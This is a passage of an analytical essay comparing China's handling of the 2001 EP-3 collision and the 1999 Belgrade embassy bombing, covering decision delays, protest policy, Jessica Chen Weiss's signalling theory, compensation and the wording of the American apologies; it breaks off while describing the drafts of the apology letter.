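The collision happened at 9:07 a.m. on Sunday 1 April. Prueher recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days, Part I* (2026) that the foreign ministry was not accepting his embassy's calls. Weiss, however, reports that the embassy made telephone contact at noon and asked to see or speak to the crew. Citing Keefe, she adds that most of the embassy's calls went unanswered or unreturned. Johnson, at the State Department, concluded that the ministry had nothing like his department's 24-hour operations centre.

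Accounts differ on when Prueher finally met Zhou Wenzhong, the assistant foreign minister. Johnson said 7 p.m. in his ADST interview, Prueher remembers a summons at about nine, and Weiss gives 9:30. The later times are more plausible, because Johnson also said the meeting came almost 12 hours after the collision. At 10 p.m. the foreign ministry announced that the American side was entirely responsible.

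They also disagree about what Zhou asked for. Prueher remembers Zhou accusing the Americans of invading China's airspace, ramming its plane and landing without permission, and demanding an apology and reparations. Wu writes that Zhou demanded only an explanation on the first evening and asked for an apology at a second meeting on 2 April. Tang says the same in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (2009). Prueher was speaking 25 years later and may have merged the two meetings. If Wu and Tang are right, then on the first night the leaders had not yet decided what they wanted.

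By then, according to Zhang, China's leaders had met during the day and put the foreign ministry in charge of coordinating the other departments. Wu writes that they had also judged the collision an accident, though Wu's source is an interview with a senior Chinese diplomat five years later. Tang, the foreign minister, was changing planes in Nice when he heard the news and did not land in Beijing until 10 a.m. on 3 April, so the ministry began negotiating without him.

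The leaders' tree-planting trip and the weekend explain only part of the delay. The Belgrade bombing also happened on a weekend, but Sasser reached the ministry the same morning and the government issued a statement by noon.

### The guidelines of 3 April

When Tang reached his office on 3 April, Zhou told him that the "Center", meaning the top party leadership, had already set the general direction and the tactics. That afternoon, Jiang deliberately raised the collision while speaking to a foreign visitor. He demanded that the United States apologize and immediately stop its surveillance along China's coast.

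According to both Zhang and Wu, the leaders issued guidelines for the whole dispute on the same day. Officials were to struggle resolutely against American misconduct but also seek an early settlement to keep relations stable. Wu says China would free the crew once the United States apologised, then deal with the aircraft, and also demand compensation and an end to the flights. This private position was softer than Jiang's public one because the crew could leave Hainan even if the United States refused to stop the flights, as it very likely would.

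The Americans could not see this. Blair and Bonfili, whom Weiss quotes, write that at this stage the demand for an apology "seemed to be the only Chinese position". On 5 April they noticed that Zhou was beginning to seem more interested in solving the problem than in arguing about the collision. Zhang writes that the leaders decided to settle the crew's release quickly when Powell expressed regret on 4 April, while Wu writes that they wanted a quick settlement from the first day. All three may be right if the leaders wanted to settle all along, agreed on terms on 3 April and saw a chance of getting them a day later. But Chinese authors also have a reason to portray their government as moderate from the start.

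Jiang left for Latin America on 4 April. Tang writes that, before the farewell ceremony, Jiang put Hu Jintao in charge and told Tang to take personal responsibility for coordinating the departments. Zhang writes that the ministry was given that role on 1 April, so Jiang was probably confirming it. A Chinese general later told the American scholar Susan Shirk that Jiang could manage the crisis "by remote control" because he had already decided how to handle it. Wilder's analysts at the CIA took the trip as a sign that Jiang did not want a crisis.

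Johnson drew the opposite lesson, telling ADST that the leaders had delegated nothing and that the process almost stopped when Jiang left, then resumed when he came back on about 9 April. This account cannot be right, because Jiang's tour was due to last two weeks, Zhou and Prueher sketched their plan the day after he left, and Tang counts eleven rounds of talks between 5 and 10 April.

### What slowed Beijing

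Prueher thought that Chinese officials wanted "a pretty good game plan" before they talked to anybody. Jim Moriarty, his political counsellor, told The Wire China that the ministry took three days to respond properly and that, as after the Belgrade bombing, it waited for the leadership to decide. This waiting is the best-supported explanation for the delays, because several participants describe it and it happened in both crises. Some of the delay was avoidable. As Wu points out, the ministry could have answered the embassy's calls or met Prueher well before the evening of 1 April, if only to brief him on the crew, and left China's official response until later.

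The leadership takes longer to decide when its members have to agree. In his chapter in Scobell and Wortzel, Swaine writes that the top leaders work towards consensus and receive information through separate bureaucratic channels. In 2001, according to a senior Chinese foreign policy adviser cited by Weiss, the leaders were tempted at first to hold large rallies and take a dramatic public stand, but Jiang opposed anything that would damage long-term relations. It is unclear how long this debate took.

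The two crises differed most in who controlled the information. In 1999 the leaders could learn the essentials from their own diplomats in Belgrade, and China held nothing that Washington wanted back. In 2001 the PLA had the witnesses, the aircraft and the crew. The Foreign Ministry promised American officials that they could meet the crew, but officers on Hainan turned them away until late on 3 April. Ted Gong, an American consular officer there, remembers local officials saying they had no telephone line to Beijing and did not know exactly what Beijing was doing.

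Messages to China's top leaders were also unreliable. Before the crisis, an aide to Jiang had warned Prueher that the foreign ministry would not always convey his views to Jiang the way he wanted. The aide named two men close to Jiang whom Prueher could approach instead. Prueher says he went through both during the negotiations.

### Did the PLA mislead the civilian leaders?

China's case after the EP-3 collision rested on two claims, that the EP-3 had suddenly turned into Wang Wei's fighter and that it had landed without asking permission. Both could only have come from the PLA, which had the account of Wang's wingman, Zhao Yu, and the radar that ground controllers used to direct the fighters. James Mulvenon, an American analyst of the Chinese military, wrote five months after the collision that the PLA's report probably passed through several levels of command before any civilian saw it,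 which gave officers several chances to change it in the military's favor (Mulvenon, in *Civil-Military Relations and the EP-3 Crisis*). He found no sign in the official media that a civilian had gone to the air base to check.

A false report could have begun as an honest mistake. The EP-3 swung hard to the left after the impact, and Godwin notes that Zhao could have mistaken this for the cause of the collision. The control tower may also have missed the distress calls because it was listening on another frequency. But Godwin rejects the Chinese claim that the fighters were flying 400 metres away. If the slow American plane had turned from that distance, it would have passed behind them, as any officer who had flown in formation should have realised.

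Moriarty believes that China's diplomats realised the PLA had deceived them only when Prueher used his hands to show Tang the geometry of the collision. He recalls that two rows of officials in suits looked shocked, while the men behind them, whom he took for PLA officers, stared straight ahead. This is an impression of people's faces, recalled 25 years later, and Tang still repeated the claim that the American plane had turned suddenly in his memoir. But Moriarty's account fits with what an American official said about an earlier episode, when the United States protested after a Chinese fighter came within 30 feet of one of its planes on Christmas Day 2000. The official said the foreign ministry seemed to know little about what the military was doing.

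The leaders also had little reason to question the PLA's account. Mulvenon observes that they could not accuse the PLA of lying without evidence, and could get evidence only by questioning its story. Jiang also wanted the generals' support to stay on as chairman of the Central Military Commission after the 2002 party congress. Mulvenon first calls the question of whether the PLA lied "perhaps unanswerable", but later says that the evidence and his interviews suggest the high command did misrepresent the collision. The first judgement is safer because there is no public proof that senior commanders knew the account was false, although the leaders very probably received a false account and some officers probably slanted it.

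The PLA's version had more influence on whom China blamed than on what it settled for. Mulvenon goes too far in arguing that it left the leaders no choice but the four conditions Jiang set out: an apology, an explanation, compensation and an end to the flights. By 3 April the leaders had already decided to release the crew in return for an apology alone, and they eventually accepted less than that. Some PLA officers complained to Mulvenon that the crew had gone home before Washington met any of the four conditions.

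### Demands made before the facts were known

Swaine describes a "commitment trap", in which leaders feel bound to act on a public demand because backing down would look weak. Both governments fell into this trap in 2001, the Americans first. At about 3 p.m. on 1 April, after six hours without a proper answer from Beijing, the US Pacific Command posted a statement on its website asking China to respect the integrity of the plane, help with repairs, and return the plane and crew immediately. Blair, who headed the command, and Bonfili later conceded that officials did not yet know all the facts and that Washington had not finished coordinating its policy. Tang complains that the statement did not mention the missing Chinese pilot. A senior Chinese diplomat told Wu that publicity had made a quiet settlement impossible.

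Bush at first said nothing, because he expected China to release the crew within 24 hours. When it did not, he made his public demand of 2 April and said China's slowness was inconsistent with its stated wish for better relations. Wu argues that this forced Jiang to respond in person and hardened China's terms. Wu is only partly right, because Zhou had already demanded an apology before Bush spoke. But a president can't drop a demand as easily as an assistant minister can, and on 3 April Jiang added the surveillance flights to China's demands. Bush responded with a tougher statement the same day. From then on, a settlement had to include something Jiang could call an apology without Bush actually giving one.

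In 1999 Beijing had limited its own options in much the same way. Within hours of the bombing, it accused NATO of attacking the embassy deliberately, which made it very hard to accept Pickering's explanation five weeks later that the cause was a targeting error. Wu, who is generally sympathetic to his government, thinks it may have decided too soon that the attack was deliberate.

Prueher thinks he and Zhou wasted two days arguing about who had hit whom. Then Kenneth Lieberthal, a China specialist from Clinton's National Security Council who happened to be in Beijing, told him that the Chinese would never admit fault. With Powell's agreement, Prueher stopped asking them to and called the event a collision. His letter of 11 April, *Amb. Prueher to Foreign Minister Tang (EP-3 Incident), 2001*, says that the full picture of what happened "is still unclear", although both governments had publicly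 assigned blame on the first day.

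## Why were protests allowed in 1999 and stopped in 2001?

Weiss argues that China's leaders allowed protests in 1999 because they expected Clinton to give way, and stopped them in 2001 because they expected Bush to stand firm. Her explanation fits both crises, but so do some simpler ones.

### How officials took over the marches of 1999

Students acted first. Some in Beijing heard about the bombing before state television reported it at noon on 8 May. They put up posters and applied to demonstrate at the US embassy. Accounts differ on whether the police or the universities gave permission, and many students marched without it. Peking University's graduate student association later counted eleven major demonstrations by the university's students, of which only five were legally registered.

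The party-led student unions then tried to take over the unofficial marches. One union leader recalled posting student officials in every corner of the campus to call in as soon as several hundred people gathered. If the crowd set off, the officials went with it, kept hold of the university's flags, and got people to shout slogans the union had prepared.

By 9 May universities were organising protests themselves. A student official at Tsinghua University told Weiss that he had been reluctant to join in the first night, even though students from Peking University came round shouting at people not to be chicken. The next day he was choosing students to fill his department's quota and arranging bread and water for them. Marchers in Beijing now wore uniforms, carried printed school banners and followed a seven-block route. An informant told Salmenkari (2003, *Three Voices of Patriotism*) that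 universities in Shanghai provided transport and that police let only students into the area outside the foreign missions.

These measures made the protests bigger as well as more orderly. On 9 May the *People's Daily* printed a photograph of the Beijing marches on its front page and said the police had approved them. The anthropologist Vanessa Fong, whom Weiss quotes, found that people in the port of Dalian had been angry since the first television report but did not dare to organise until the press suggested the government would call protesting patriotic.

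The authorities also tried to keep other grievances out of the protests. The Independent wrote that there were more unemployed people in the crowds by the second evening, and that police were reportedly detaining dissidents. In The Nation's *Tiananmen Plus Ten*, the dissident Zha Jianguo said security officials had warned him to be extra careful, because China would no longer need to worry about foreign pressure over human rights.

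On the first night of the 1999 protests, the authorities came close to losing control. A senior White House official told Weiss that the crowd nearly overran the US embassy in Beijing and that staff destroyed sensitive documents. The staff reported that protesters would probably break in within a few hours. American officials warned China that there would be an international incident if its security forces did not step in.

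### Hu's speech and the end of the protests

Hu Jintao's television speech aired at 6 p.m. on 9 May. Hu (1999) called the bombing criminal and barbaric. He said the government "firmly supports and protects" all legal protest, but warned against "overreaction" and against people who might use the occasion to disrupt public order. He promised to protect foreigners and their embassies. As he spoke, protesters were throwing chunks of concrete at the American and British embassies, according to The Irish Times' *Embassies feel brunt of Chinese anger*. Hundreds of riot police took up positions outside the US embassy in the early hours of 10 May.

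People interpreted Hu's speech differently. Albright cited it as proof that Beijing supported the demonstrations. A woman who had been a student at People's University told Weiss that Hu's call for calm had angered her, because China had just taken "a blow to the head". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's history of the crisis quotes the passage supporting lawful protest and omits the warning. The warning mattered more at the time because it was new, whereas officials had been approving marches since Saturday.

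Salmenkari was in Beijing and kept a diary of the television news. For about 36 hours after the bombing, editors had no detailed guidance from above. Around midnight on 8 May, almost every channel showed the marches, with interviews that looked spontaneous, including one with a policeman who backed the demonstrators. The footage showed only orderly columns of students, with no stone-throwing. The national broadcaster, CCTV, last reported from the street protests in its seven o'clock bulletin on 9 May, an hour after Hu's speech, and had dropped the subject by nine.

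Some local channels were slower to change. Hunan television showed a student demanding blood for blood, and both Hunan and Beijing stations were still showing marches on 10 May. Salmenkari assumes, as the simplest explanation, that journalists were using their own judgement. If so, foreigners who treated everything on Chinese television as government policy would have thought the government more belligerent than it was.

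Chinese media did not report the American apologies until 11 May. In one of them, a letter to Tang Jiaxuan published in USINFO's *Albright Apologizes for Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*, Albright said there was "absolutely no intention" to hit the embassy. The Irish Times reported that the *People's Daily* mentioned NATO's denial of intent only to dismiss it as "chicanery".

Withholding the apologies from the public probably prolonged the anger. Lin Yijin, a journalism student quoted in a news digest by the Nautilus Institute (1999), said that people wanted an explanation and an apology that would restore their dignity. Lin did not take the slogans about blood too seriously. When the press reported the apologies, it also carried Jiang's appeal to study and work harder. The students could now see a result from their marches, at a time when officials were trying to end them.

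On 10 May universities and workplaces received orders to wind down the protests. The next day officials stopped several hundred students on their way to the US embassy, told them the march was illegal and threatened to discipline them. About half went back to campus on government buses. Several student union leaders told the rest to ignore the officials, who let them carry on. Sasser had feared a new wave of protest on 12 May, when the ashes of the dead journalists reached Beijing, but none came.

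Officials gave students other outlets, such as campus meetings, flag-raising ceremonies and poster-writing. At a meeting at Fudan University in Shanghai, Salmenkari heard a professor put the official line into a rhyme about wanting neither weakness nor chaos. In April 1989 the party had called student demonstrators conspirators, and much of the movement it later crushed in Tiananmen Square had demanded a retraction. Salmenkari suggests this experience may explain why the government praised the students' motives in 1999 while taking control of their marches.

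### Quiet newspapers and angry websites in 2001

The *People's Daily* reported the EP-3 collision in a single story on page four, under a neutral headline. The *Beijing Youth Daily* had won an award from the party's Propaganda Department for its extensive coverage of the embassy bombing, but by the third day of the EP-3 crisis it had printed only two short agency reports. The Propaganda Department issued guidelines after the leadership met on 3 April. The next day, the *People's Daily* ran a long front-page article on public security that used the word "stability" eleven times.

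People were much angrier online. The *People's Daily* website compared the United States to "an ant in a hot frying pan", and users of Chinese sites called for a boycott of American goods. A foreign policy scholar in Shanghai told Weiss that the leaders wanted "to let a little frustration out" without letting the incident escalate. Angry posts suited that purpose better than marches because marchers could damage an embassy.

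The streets stayed quiet after the 2001 collision. A PLA colonel told Susan Shirk that there would have been "demonstrations everywhere" if the universities had not stopped students from marching. When several people held up anti-American banners at the US embassy around 5 April, police quickly took them away.

Chinese media also treated American expressions of regret differently. In 1999 they held back President Clinton's apology. In 2001 they reported Bush's regret "with unusual speed" and presented it as a softening of the American position, although it fell well short of an apology. By then China's leaders wanted the public to believe a settlement was near.

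### Protest as a costly signal

Every government in a dispute has a reason to exaggerate its resolve, meaning its willingness to accept losses rather than give way. Other governments therefore discount what it says and look for a costly signal, an act too damaging or risky for a bluffing government. Elected leaders can send one by taking a public stand, because voters may punish them for backing down, a penalty political scientists call audience costs.

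China's leaders face no such elections, although their public can still disapprove of them. In two survey experiments described in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Chinese citizens thought worse of their government if it explicitly threatened force and then did nothing, but they approved of vague threats that came to nothing. Beijing can therefore speak angrily with little risk of public disapproval unless it explicitly threatens force, which it did not do in 1999.

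Weiss argues that allowing street protests can show a government's resolve in a way that words alone cannot, for two reasons. First, the government risks its own survival, because a crowd that gathers to denounce foreigners may decide that its own leaders are too weak or corrupt to defend the country. Second, protests become harder to stop as they grow. Clearing a large crowd takes more police than turning back a few early arrivals, people fight harder to keep a right they have begun to use, and suppressing patriots makes a government look unpatriotic. Once the crowds are out, leaders have a strong reason to hold firm abroad, and Weiss compares this pressure to the pressure Congress puts on a democratic leader.

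The foreign government then has a reason to offer something that will send the crowds home. But it must believe that the danger to the regime is real and prefer the current leaders to whoever might replace them. Weiss thinks it usually will prefer them, because a nationalist uprising would probably bring more belligerent people to power.

Conversely, a government that stops a patriotic protest shows that it wants to settle, because stopping the protest makes it less popular. Jessica Chen Weiss told The Diplomat that preventing demonstrations in 2001 helped China send "a signal of reassurance" to the Bush administration. *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) concludes from the two crises that China's handling of the protests affected what Americans believed about its resolve.

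She describes the choice as a calculation of risk against return. The following inequality is a simplified reconstruction of her argument and does not appear in her dissertation. The government allows protest if

pG > (1 − p)C + rL

where p is the chance that Washington concedes, G is China's gain if it does, C is the cost of a standoff if it does not, r is the risk that the protest turns on the regime, and L is what the leaders would lose in that case. Forbidding protest counts as zero. With invented numbers, the two crises look like this:

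| | 1999 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Washington concedes (p) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Gain from a concession (G) | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of a standoff (C) | 10 | 10 |
| Risk that protest turns on the regime (r) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Loss if it does (L) | 100 | 100 |
| Expected gain, pG | 8 | 3 |
| Expected cost, (1 − p)C + rL | 2 + 5 = 7 | 7 + 2 = 9 |
| Decision | Allow | Forbid |

In this example Beijing allows the more dangerous protest because it is more confident that Washington will give way. But the margin in 1999 is thin. If r had been 0.07 instead of 0.05, the expected cost would have been 9 and the government would have forbidden the marches. This is why it might send student officials along with flags and approved slogans.

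### What the leaders expected from Washington

Weiss treats the stakes in the two near crises as roughly equal, since each tested China's reputation for toughness. That leaves American resolve and the danger at home to explain why China allowed protests in 1999 but stopped them in 2001.

Her evidence on resolve begins with the two presidents' positions on Taiwan. Clinton had taken a position in 1998 that Beijing liked, while Bush had stressed the American commitment to defend the island, which China's ambassador called "a very dangerous statement". The first American reactions were also more conciliatory in 1999. Sasser expressed regret a few hours before the protests began, while in 2001 no American official expressed regret over the missing pilot until the third day. Bush also had more to lose at home by giving way, because China was holding 24 Americans.

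This makes it plausible that the leaders expected more from Clinton than from Bush, but none of it shows that they reasoned this way. When they met on the morning of 8 May, they had at most Sasser's condolences, since Clinton did not speak publicly until 2:35 a.m. on 9 May, Beijing time. The parts Weiss quotes from the orders about students that followed do not mention how Washington might respond.

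The interviews about 2001 can also be read as evidence that China's leaders thought a standoff would be very damaging, which is different from thinking that Bush would never yield. The scholar in Shanghai said the leaders did not want the collision to derail relations just after Qian Qichen's successful visit to Washington, and a Chinese military officer said much the same to Shirk. If C is 20 in the example for 2001, Beijing should forbid protest even if it thinks Washington is 70 per cent likely to concede, because the expected gain is 7 and the expected loss is 8. Weiss's account needs only a small change to allow for this, but the American president's stubbornness would then be a less important part of the explanation.

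Her evidence that protest was more dangerous in 1999 is stronger. The tenth anniversary of the Tiananmen killings was less than a month away. On 25 April, 10,000 followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, had gathered without warning outside the leadership's compound in Beijing, which badly frightened the government. The leaders also knew that protests against Japan in 1985 had helped start the pro-democracy movements of 1986 and 1989. A senior university official recalled that the government was very worried about losing control if a large anti-American demonstration broke out.

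### How Americans read the protests

On the second day Sasser, trapped in his embassy, said the demonstration was "exceeding government expectations" and might get out of control. Under Weiss's theory, that impression would help Beijing. But within a day or two, most of Washington had decided that the Chinese government was running the demonstration.

Senator Joseph Lieberman, a Democrat, called the protests "intentional", and Senator John McCain, a Republican, said the Chinese were orchestrating them "for some political reason". Defense Secretary Cohen told a Senate committee to distinguish between "righteous indignation and calculated exploitation". A *Washington Post* editorial of 11 May described the government's buses, placards and lists of approved slogans, and urged Clinton not to be bullied into unwise concessions. The Heritage Foundation's *Beijing Hardliners Gain Stronger Hand*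 (1999) took the buses as a sure sign that the police had organised the demonstrations.

The buses are weaker evidence of state orchestration than they seem. Officials also used them to take students back to campus, and providing transport let the police decide who reached the embassies. Weiss told The Diplomat that stage management is often meant to keep protests under control. The historian Jeffrey Wasserstrom noticed in *Student Protests in Fin de Siècle China* that critics of the 1999 students used the same language as critics of the 1989 ones, describing them as gullible young people controlled by hidden manipulators.

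Weiss argues that the Americans' scepticism, right or wrong, deprived China of leverage, because they did not think protests that Beijing could stop were a danger to Beijing. The United States refused to pause the air war or to soften its terms on trade. On 27 May Stanley Roth, of the State Department, told the Senate that anyone who expected the crisis to win China concessions on trade, human rights or Tibet was "dangerously mistaken", according to the USC US-China Institute's text. He also complained that China had failed for several days to protect American diplomats. In answer to questions, he said that the way Beijing had "handled and managed and orchestrated" the protests showed it was using them for its own purposes.

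With the invented numbers for 1999, flags and buses might reduce r from 0.07 to 0.05, which makes protest worth allowing. But if Washington notices them and p falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the expected gain drops to 7 and the expected cost rises to 8, so the government should not have allowed the protest.

Weiss is probably right that orchestration weakened the signal the protests sent, but she may overstate how much that signal had achieved before then. She attributes the early apologies partly to American fears that the situation would get out of hand. A government that had just bombed an embassy by mistake would very likely have apologised anyway, and Sasser did so before anyone marched. She also acknowledges that the damage to American missions hardened opinion in Washington, which it would have done even if the protests had looked spontaneous.

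### Was the government too weak to refuse?

The strongest alternative to Weiss's theory is that the leaders had no real choice in 1999. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao, whom she cites, wrote that most of the leaders feared the students would turn on the government if it banned the marches. The Los Angeles Times' 11 May analysis, *More Than Bombing Roils the Waters of U.S.-Sino Relations*, accused Beijing of orchestrating the protests but added that Jiang and Zhu may have had "little alternative but to ride the wave".

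Weiss replies that allowing the marches made a revolt more likely, that the government ended them within days, and that it banned protests in 2001 despite public anger. She adds that the official media were part of the reason people were angrier in 1999.

There is some evidence against her last point. In August and September 1999 Zhao surveyed 1,211 students, chosen at random from their dormitories at three leading Beijing universities. Zhao reports in *An Angle on Nationalism in China Today* that 75 per cent thought the US government had bombed the embassy on purpose and only 4 per cent thought it could have been a technical error. Students who followed the Chinese media closely were only slightly more likely to blame the US government (a correlation of 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match). Most had also seen or heard some Western news.

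These correlations could miss an effect that the official coverage had on everyone. Still, students began organising before the noon broadcast, so state television did not create the first wave of anger. Zhao also found that the anger was short-lived. Students rated countering international hegemony last among eight national goals, well behind economic growth and fighting corruption. This may help explain why the government could end the protests in four days without serious trouble.

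The left side of the inequality can also include S, the harm to the government from refusing to allow the marches. If S was 8 in 1999, the government should have allowed them even if it thought Washington only 40 per cent likely to concede, since 4 + 8 is more than 6 + 5. S was probably large on the first afternoon, when most of the Peking University marches were unregistered. It explains the second day less convincingly, because universities were then filling quotas, and a government that was only giving way to its students would not have needed to recruit more of them.

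### Diversion and lessons learned

Many Americans suspected that the protests were a diversion. Roth publicly wondered whether Beijing wanted to draw attention away from the Tiananmen anniversary. The protests did help the government at home. Salmenkari points out that students were now marching in support of their rulers, whereas the last time the world had seen Chinese students in large numbers, in 1989, they were protesting against them.

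Weiss objects that many of the marches began without the government, that nationalist crowds tend to turn on their rulers, and that students who felt manipulated came away disillusioned. She also argues that a distraction works only if the government can show a victory abroad. Her best evidence is that many marches started unofficially, because leaders who wanted a distraction would hardly have left students to begin them and sent officials to catch up afterward. But once they had failed to prevent the marches, the leaders may well have welcomed the distraction.

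The other common explanation, which Wu gives, is that Beijing learned from the 1999 embassy bombing and so prevented demonstrations after the collision. Weiss answers that the leaders did not need this lesson, because they had worried about losing control before the 1999 marches started and had already banned protests against Japan in 1990 and 1996.

Even if China's leaders already knew that crowds were dangerous, they could still have learned from seeing one burn a consul general's house in 1999, and the same men were in charge in 2001. They had also seen that the marches did little to impress Washington. A stronger objection to this explanation is that Beijing kept using protest after 2001. It tolerated demonstrations against Japan in 2005 and 2012, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2014), so if the leaders learned something in 1999, it was to be more selective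 about which protests to allow.

Weiss's explanation of another dispute may also apply to 2001. She told The Diplomat that China probably shut down calls for protest against Vietnam in 2014 because it already controlled the disputed islands and did not need to show more resolve. In April 2001, unlike in 1999, China was holding an American crew and aircraft, so it did not need crowds to get Washington's attention. Crowds would also have made the detention look more like a hostage crisis, which both governments wanted to avoid.

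### What two cases can settle

Too much changed between the two crises to isolate one cause. By 2001 there was a new American president, the danger at home had receded, and China's leaders had been through the 1999 crisis. China was also holding the American crew, and most experts found it easier to believe that the collision was an accident than that the bombing was. Weiss's theory, the weak-state theory and the diversion theory all predict more protest in 1999, so we can't tell which is right from the outcomes alone.

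Weiss acknowledges that her judgements of American resolve and domestic risk "remain highly subjective", because they concern what leaders believed about things that never happened. She made those judgements years later, knowing what Beijing had decided, and relied mainly on public statements and on interviews with people outside the top leadership. In her favour, she had worked out the theory without reference to either crisis.

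The timing of the shutdown also fits Weiss's theory imperfectly. If protest was a bargaining tool, Beijing gave it up on 12 May, before Pickering had explained anything and before compensation talks had produced any money. Weiss could argue that the tool stopped working once Washington recognized the tactic. It is at least as likely that the leaders ended the marches out of fear once they had an apology they could publish.

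The most probable account of 1999 therefore combines the theories. In this account, students pressured the government into allowing protests on the first day. The leaders then found the marches useful against Washington and at home, and stopped them when they became too dangerous. Expectations about Clinton may have made the leaders more willing to take the risk, but there is little direct evidence for this. The leaders' motives in 2001 are clearer: they wanted a settlement and thought protests would make one harder to reach. Later crises are unlikely to help distinguish between the theories, because street protest has been rare in China since 2012.

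## What did China mean by an apology, and what did it get?

American leaders apologised within a day of the 1999 embassy bombing, but Beijing treated their apologies as inadequate. In 2001 the US government accepted less blame and refused to apologise for the collision, yet Beijing settled for weaker words, releasing the EP-3's crew in return for a letter containing the phrase "very sorry".

### What became of the four demands of 1999

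By Wu's count, the Americans had expressed regret or apologised five times before Tang Jiaxuan presented China's demands on the afternoon of 10 May. Wu says the Chinese found fault with most of these attempts. Defense Secretary Cohen and CIA director Tenet said they deeply regretted the loss of life, but in Chinese an apology is more formal than regret and implies accepting responsibility. Clinton spoke informally to reporters in Oklahoma, and when they asked whether the bombing was barbaric, he said it was not and used the word for the ethnic cleansing in Kosovo. Albright apologised in her letter to Tang, but she also defended the air war and accused China of siding with Milosevic.

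Tang asked for an open and official apology to the Chinese government, the Chinese people and the victims' relatives. Later that day, Washington time, Clinton told the Chinese people and their leaders, "I apologize, I regret this." He was speaking at a White House event on youth violence, which was hardly more formal than the one in Oklahoma. Yet Wu calls 10 May the turning point of the crisis. Beijing probably cared more about hearing the president say "apologize" than about the setting.

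| Demand of 10 May 1999 | What the United States did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An open and official apology | Clinton apologised in public on 10 May | Met |
| A complete and thorough investigation | Pickering presented the findings in mid-June | Met, but China rejected the findings |
| Prompt publication of detailed results | The State Department published Pickering's presentation, and Tenet testified in July | Mostly met, after five weeks |
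| Severe punishment of those responsible | The CIA dismissed one employee and disciplined six in April 2000 | Partly met at best, and China rejected the penalties |

Washington did not refuse any of these demands outright, but it never accepted China's accusation that the bombing was deliberate. Clinton apologised for a mistake, not for an attack as China wanted. The two sides argued over punishment for the same reason, since one dismissal and six reprimands are ordinary penalties for carelessness but far too light for a deliberate bombing.

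Pickering told the Chinese ambassador about the penalties on 8 April 2000, and two days later China again demanded that the United States punish those responsible. According to Dumbaugh, the December 1999 property agreement rested on the presumption that China would stop demanding explanation, apology or punishment. American officials said the matter was closed. Repeating the demand did Beijing little harm, and it kept on record that China had never accepted the American account.

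Wu thinks China might have reacted very differently if Clinton had promptly apologised and promised an investigation, punishment and compensation. A faster and fuller apology would probably have helped, but it is unlikely to have prevented the first day's marches, which students began organising before most Americans were awake.

### Paying without admitting liability

China soon added a fifth demand, for what the Chinese Foreign Ministry calls "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation. China would receive $4.5 million for the victims and $28 million for the embassy, and it agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage to the American missions, leaving it a net $29.63 million.

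David Andrews, the State Department's legal adviser, called the $4.5 million "humanitarian payments". The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Pay $4.5 Million for Bombing of Chinese Embassy in Yugoslavia* attributes this wording to a fear that people would see the money as compensation and make similar claims. A government can make a voluntary payment to the families without conceding that it owes them money, setting a precedent for other victims, or first settling who was at fault. The Chinese Foreign Ministry called the money compensation in its own account, so the Chinese public could believe that Washington had paid what it owed.

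The Americans were more willing to use the word "compensate" for the embassy building. Andrews (1999), in *State Legal Adviser on PRC Embassy Bombing Compensation*, said both sides considered the figures fair, and the official summary of his remarks described the $28 million as money to "compensate China". This may be partly because China was also paying for damaged American buildings.

The $28 million was based on what the State Department thought a comparable building in Belgrade would cost. It also covered temporary housing, antiques, furnishings and technical equipment. The earlier $4.5 million had come from the Pentagon's discretionary funds, but $28 million was too much for those funds, so the administration had to ask Congress for it. Dumbaugh warned that some members might object to replacing equipment that China had reportedly used for spying.

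The two governments never agreed on a payment for the 2001 collision. Calling a payment voluntary is much less useful when the payer denies causing the harm.

### The Chinese words for regret

Chinese has several words for "sorry", which differ in formality and in how much blame the speaker accepts.

| Chinese | Rough English | What it concedes |
|---|---|---|
| *yihan* | regret | Nothing. The speaker wishes it had not happened |
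| *wanxi* | sorrow at a loss | Nothing. The speaker sympathises |
| *duibuqi* | sorry, excuse me | Usually a small fault, but too casual for a government |
| *baoqian* | sorry, apologetic | Some fault |
| *qianyi* | apology, apologetic feelings | Some fault, but vaguely |
| *daoqian* | to apologise | Fault, formally |

Jiang used the word *daoqian* when he demanded an apology in April 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘Very Sorry’ Proves to Be Key Phrase*. A Chinese language expert told the newspaper that *baoqian* and *daoqian* are, strictly speaking, no different. He considered the character *qian* important because it implies that the speaker is at fault and sincere. Without it, he thought, there would have been no way to end the standoff.

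The boundaries in the table are therefore less clear than they look. An English speaker can say "sorry" to mean anything from *wanxi* to *daoqian*, so a translator has to choose, while "regret" leaves much less choice.

### The five-step plan

On the first evening of the EP-3 crisis, Prueher offered "regret" for the lost pilot and plane, according to Tang. Powell and Bush used the same word in public on 4 and 5 April. But Jiang said the American side "should apologize to the Chinese people", according to an Associated Press report of 4 April carried by Nautilus Institute (2001).

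On 5 April Prueher and Zhou Wenzhong agreed on the order in which to settle the dispute:

1. China would publish the paragraph of Powell's letter to Qian Qichen in which he regretted the loss of the pilot.
2. Prueher would write an official letter expressing sorrow over the death and regret that the EP-3 had entered Chinese airspace.
3. China would release the crew.
4. The two sides would meet to discuss how to avoid such accidents.
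5. They would arrange the return of the plane.

The first step took Washington almost no effort, because Powell had already written the paragraph, and it gave Beijing something to show the public before it released anyone. The second and third steps exchanged a US statement for the crew's release. China's leaders had privately chosen that trade on 3 April, and Wu gives their formula as "you apologize, we release the crew members". Neither government would change its position on the cause of the collision or the surveillance flights, so the plan left both to a meeting that would take place after the crew was home and did not have to decide anything.

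The plan did not specify what the letter in the second step would contain, and Zhou and Prueher spent most of the next week working that out.

### From "regret" to "very sorry"

Tang gives the most detailed account of the drafts, though he presents the episode as a Chinese victory. He says China wanted the letter to apologize for the collision, the pilot's death and the landing; to admit that the plane had entered without permission; and to thank China for its treatment of the crew.

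The first American draft arrived on the evening of 5 April and expressed only "concern" about the pilot, Wang Wei. The next morning, the Americans sent a second draft in which they offered regret to his family and comrades but said they could not apologise for the accident. They sent a third that evening, saying that Bush had approved it and that there would be no further changes. China still asked for changes the following morning and received a fourth draft by noon.

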